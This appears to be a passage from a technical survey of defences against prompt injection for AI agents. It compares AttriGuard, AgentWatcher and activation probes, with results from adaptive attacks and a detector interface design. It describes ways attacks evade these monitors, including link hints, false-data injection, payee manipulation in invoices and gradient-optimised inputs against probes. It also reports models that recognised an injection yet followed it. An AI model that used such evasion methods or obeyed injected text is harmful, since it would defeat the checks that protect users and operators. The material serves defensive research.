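AgentWatcher's evaluation also included adaptive attacks, but only on the code-completion dataset. Two automated attacks that received feedback from both models succeeded 6% and 8% of the time, compared with 55% and 60% without AgentWatcher. Four hand-written attacks, meant to make the monitor treat the text as safe or outside its scope, succeeded 3–9% of the time. None of these four was designed to draw attention away from the planted line so that the monitor would never receive it.

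### AttriGuard's comparison run

AttriGuard keeps the user's request, rewrites the tool outputs so they no longer read like instructions, and checks whether the agent would still propose the same action. MELON, described earlier, instead removes the request and keeps the outputs.

In the meeting-notes task, it would work as follows:

1. The agent reads the original email and proposes to write to the boss and the outsider.
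2. An auxiliary model rewrites the email. It turns structured data into sentences and commands into third-person statements. At the strictest setting, it also weakens claims that an action is necessary.
3. The agent's own model receives the user's task, its earlier actions and the rewritten email, and proposes the next call. The software doesn't run this call.
4. The software compares the two proposals. It blocks the original call if the comparison run didn't use the same tool and allows it if both the tool and arguments match. If only the arguments differ, an LLM judge decides whether the original call still fits the task.
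5. If the call fails the test, the agent receives an empty result with a warning and can continue.

Here, the agent in the comparison run would probably write only to the boss. Both runs use the same tool, so the judge would have to detect the extra address.

Both runs share the same earlier actions. Otherwise, harmless differences in planning could accumulate until the two runs were no longer comparable.

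*AttriGuard* defines the quantity it is trying to estimate as the control effect of the tool outputs on a call *c*:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c).

Here p(c) is the probability of the call with the original outputs, and p₀(c) is its probability when the outputs supply facts but don't steer the agent. If the probability falls from 90% to 1%, the effect is about 4.5. If it falls only to 80%, the effect is about 0.1. Commercial models don't normally provide these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses one comparison run as a rough substitute.

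The agent still works from the original outputs because rewriting can lose details such as account numbers. When GPT-4.1-mini worked only from rewritten outputs, it completed 61.8% of tasks, compared with 70.6% under the normal design.

None of the four static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard. Task completion fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama 3.3 70B but rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rise may reflect variation between runs or the extra planning instruction that AttriGuard gives the agent. These figures aren't directly comparable with AgentWatcher's. PIGuard, which both studies tested, lowered AgentDojo task completion by 2 percentage points in one and 23 in the other.

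False alarms are a bigger problem in long tasks because every legitimate tool call has to pass the comparison. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can need many tool calls, Llama's completion rate fell by about 20 percentage points.

The comparison runs also make the agent much slower. With AttriGuard, the average time per task rose from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds on Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds on Llama. Input to the Llama agent roughly doubled, not counting the auxiliary model's usage.

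### Adaptive tests on 61 cases

*AttriGuard* used a modified version of Nasr and colleagues' search for its adaptive tests. The first test covered 61 randomly chosen AgentDojo cases and allowed up to 200 attempts per case. A second test, on Gemini, allowed 500.

| Defence | Gemini, 200 attempts | Gemini, 500 attempts | Llama, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52.5% | 57.4% | 55.7% |
| PromptArmor | 29.5% | 31.1% | 41.0% |
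| MELON | 82.0% | 90.2% | – |
| AttriGuard | 6.6% | 6.6% | 9.8% |

AttriGuard's 6.6% is four of 61 cases, with a plausible range of 3–16%. AttriGuard clearly did better than the other defences on Gemini. MELON also uses the agent's actions but did worst, so access to actions doesn't protect an agent by itself, and the design of the comparison matters too.

The extra 300 attempts didn't defeat AttriGuard in any new case, although a different attack method might have. These tests used AttriGuard's strictest rewriting setting, while its static results and delays were measured at the middle setting. In a separate test on GPT-4.1-mini, the strictest setting lowered task completion by about 3 percentage points more than the middle setting did.

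### When the injected action resembles a legitimate step

All the successful attacks on AttriGuard made the agent visit a particular website. The attacker only had to hint that the site had more information, since an agent researching a question might reasonably follow such a link. The agent proposed the same visit in the comparison run, so AttriGuard allowed it.

*AttriGuard* excludes tasks in which the user lets an untrusted document fully determine the harmful action, such as a request to complete every item on a to-do list. The invoice attack that got past PIGuard is similar, because the agent took the account number from the bill. Rewriting the bill in the third person would leave that number in place, so the agent would probably make the same payment in AttriGuard's comparison run. AgentWatcher could also miss the attack, because one of its exceptions allows instructions that lead to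 a tool call the task requires.

Attackers can also plant false data that contains no instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo with an agent that already resisted planted instructions. False data succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for planted instructions. Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 false-data texts but 35% of the 935 instruction attacks. A rewriting step like AttriGuard's would have little to remove from false data.

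*APEX* (2026) argues that tests like AttriGuard's measure what drove an action, not what the user authorised. In an audit it cites, dependence on retrieved data alone made a call look more like an attack, and on average this shifted the signal further than redirecting a payment to someone the user had never named. An operator who made the test stricter could therefore block legitimate payments before catching the fraudulent one. The detector needs to know whether the user approved the payee. Running the model again can't supply that information, but a saved list of payees or a question to the user could.

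### Five ways to read a model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. They might reveal an injection whose wording looks harmless, but a model can detect an instruction without following it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted five methods to the same prompts to test which of these events each one detects:

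- PIShield applies a linear classifier to the activations at the end of the prompt. Its training examples are clean and injected prompts.
- Attention Tracker measures how much attention has shifted from the user's task to the outside text.
- A role probe, based on the work of Ye and colleagues, measures how closely the model's representation of the outside text resembles that of a system prompt.
- An exposure probe estimates whether the agent has just read an injection. It is a linear classifier trained on steps from AgentDojo.
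- J-Lens, an interpretability method from Anthropic, translates activations into words the model may be about to use. A classifier then looks for ideas such as "fraud" or "injection".

Attention Tracker's score is easy to calculate. For each selected attention head, the software adds up the attention on the trusted task, T, and on the untrusted text, U:

score = 1 − average of T / (T + U).

If 30% of this attention goes to the task and 70% to the outside text, the score is 0.7.

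Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, tested 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. Each prompt contained a user's task and outside text containing planted instructions. Two LLM judgments determined whether the response substantially followed those instructions, and a third settled unclear cases. The attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma.

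They then compared the successful attacks, and separately the unsuccessful ones, with the same 1,000 harmless texts, all in the same prompt template. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
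| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, while the other three were better at detecting attacks that worked. On Gemma, J-Lens could barely distinguish successful attacks from harmless text.

PIShield had the best overall AUROC on Gemma, at 0.935, but Attention Tracker was better at detecting the attacks that Gemma followed. An operator who looked only at the overall score would miss this difference, which matters because catching an attack that the agent would have refused anyway prevents much less harm.

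Gupta and Tembey suggest that obvious injections are easier for the model to recognise and to refuse. However, recognition doesn't reliably lead to refusal. They cite a study of Qwen3-8B in which the exposure probe flagged 634 injected steps. In 47% of these, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

The successful attacks may also differ from the others in wording. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that presented the planted instruction as authoritative. These make up 41% of the successes on Gemma, so a detector might be responding partly to the added wording. But that can't fully explain the split between methods, which also appears on Qwen, where the stronger versions make up only 7% of the successes.

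The study measured text responses to single prompts, not tool calls. It also does not report false-positive rates at fixed thresholds or the delay each check adds, and an operator would need both to choose among these methods.

### Harmless text in the same place and format

Gupta and Tembey's harmless texts use the same template as the attacks but have different contents. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) uses closer matches to the attacks on six open models in AgentDojo. A "clean twin" comes from the same step of the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" puts a harmless notice in the attack's format.

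They trained linear probes with the same recipe as the exposure probe above. The usual training data comes only from attacked runs, with harmless examples taken from other steps of those runs. The probes' AUROC was close to 1 in the usual test, which uses applications they had trained on. But a classifier that used only position in the conversation and text length scored 0.96–0.98.

At a threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged a median 80% of clean twins, 98% of look-alikes and 90% of harmless instructions addressed to a person. After Kale and Vishwanath added twins and look-alikes to the training data and changed the classifier, the medians fell to 17%, 11% and 33%, mostly because of the new training data.

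These probes are meant to choose which tool outputs go to a slower second check. Out of every million outputs, the usual probe at the default threshold would send 315,000 to that check, while the new probe would send 74,000. At one second per check, that would take about 88 hours with the usual probe and 21 with the new one. At a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of normal outputs, the new probe caught a median of 95% of successful attacks, compared with 79% for the usual one.

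The activation probe's advantage over text classifiers was smaller than these figures might suggest. Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple word-frequency classifier on the improved data. In applications absent from training, it caught 87% of successful attacks and the probe caught 74% when they set the threshold using the new application's harmless outputs. When they kept the threshold from the training applications, the text classifier caught only 38% and the probe caught 82%. An operator who can't collect harmless outputs from a new application would therefore do better with the probe.

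Attention Tracker was the strongest signal for successful attacks against Gupta and Tembey's controls, but neither study tested it on clean twins or look-alikes.

### Attacks on an activation detector

*Get my drift?* (2024), an early study of activation-based detection, suggested that such detectors would probably not be easy to evade, partly because an attack would have to work with whatever task the user had given, which the attacker may not know.

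*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether altered attacks could evade classifiers that read the activations of Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model. A linear classifier at layer 24 caught every attack altered in any of five ways, including digit substitution, synonyms and Base64 encoding. A classifier at layer 1 caught only 13.3% of the attacks altered by digit substitution. Classifiers that read deeper layers therefore seem to resist many of the changes that fool text classifiers.

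Wen and colleagues then used gradients to optimise attacks against the layer-24 score. At a 5% false-positive rate, detection fell from 100% to 48%, and the attacks still worked on the model. The same changes reduced the detection rate of Protect AI's text classifier only from 62.5% to 60.0%. Using both detectors would therefore help against this attacker, but they didn't optimise an attack against both at once.

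The attacker had full access to the model and the detector, which would be unusual for a private deployment. The study doesn't show how well attacks developed on a similar classifier would transfer. Most of its prompts were also direct injections in the user's message.

### What each backend needs from the agent

| Backend | Inputs beyond the checked text | Model access | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|
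| Text classifier | None | Its own model | Tens of milliseconds per segment |
| AgentWatcher | Task, earlier tool outputs, proposed action | Weights of an open model, which can differ from the agent's | 8.2 seconds per check |
| AttriGuard | Task, earlier actions and outputs, proposed action | Repeated calls to the agent's model | Nearly three times the usual task time |
| Activation probe | The agent's full prompt | Activations of the agent's own model | Little if it reuses the agent's computation |

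These backends can't simply replace a text classifier at the tool-result gate. When a tool output arrives, the agent has not yet proposed an action for AgentWatcher or AttriGuard to check. An activation probe can run before the agent responds, but only after the agent's model has processed the text.

A commercial model service may not provide activations. Even with an open model, the operator may need to change how the model runs. Attention Tracker needs attention weights, which faster implementations of attention don't return. J-Lens uses up to 20 tokens of the response, so Gupta and Tembey's version can't always give a result before generation starts.

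The interface described earlier can support these backends if each one declares where it runs and what it needs:

```
describe() returns
    position    "tool result", "before response" or "action"
    requires    inputs the backend cannot run without
    accepts     extra inputs it can use

check(text, source, inputs)

inputs may include
    user_task       the user's request
    history         earlier actions and tool outputs
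    proposed_call   the tool and its arguments
    rerun           a function that calls the agent's model
    activations     values from specified layers and tokens
```

A text classifier would need none of these inputs, Liu's LLM judges would need the user's task, and AttriGuard would need the first four. At startup, the software can check that the agent supplies every input each backend needs, and exit if any are missing. If an input becomes unavailable later, the check should return "error", because a "clean" verdict would let unchecked text or actions through.

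The `rerun` function must return a proposed call without running it, or AttriGuard could send a real email while making its comparison. The function also needs a limit on time and cost.

Optional inputs can change a detector's error rates, as Liu found when adding the user's request to Sheltron's input. The log should therefore record which inputs each check used, and the operator needs a separate threshold for each combination. For an activation probe, the version field should also include the exact version of the agent's model. A probe trained on one model's activations can't be expected to work on another's, so the operator must retrain and retest the probe when the agent's model changes.
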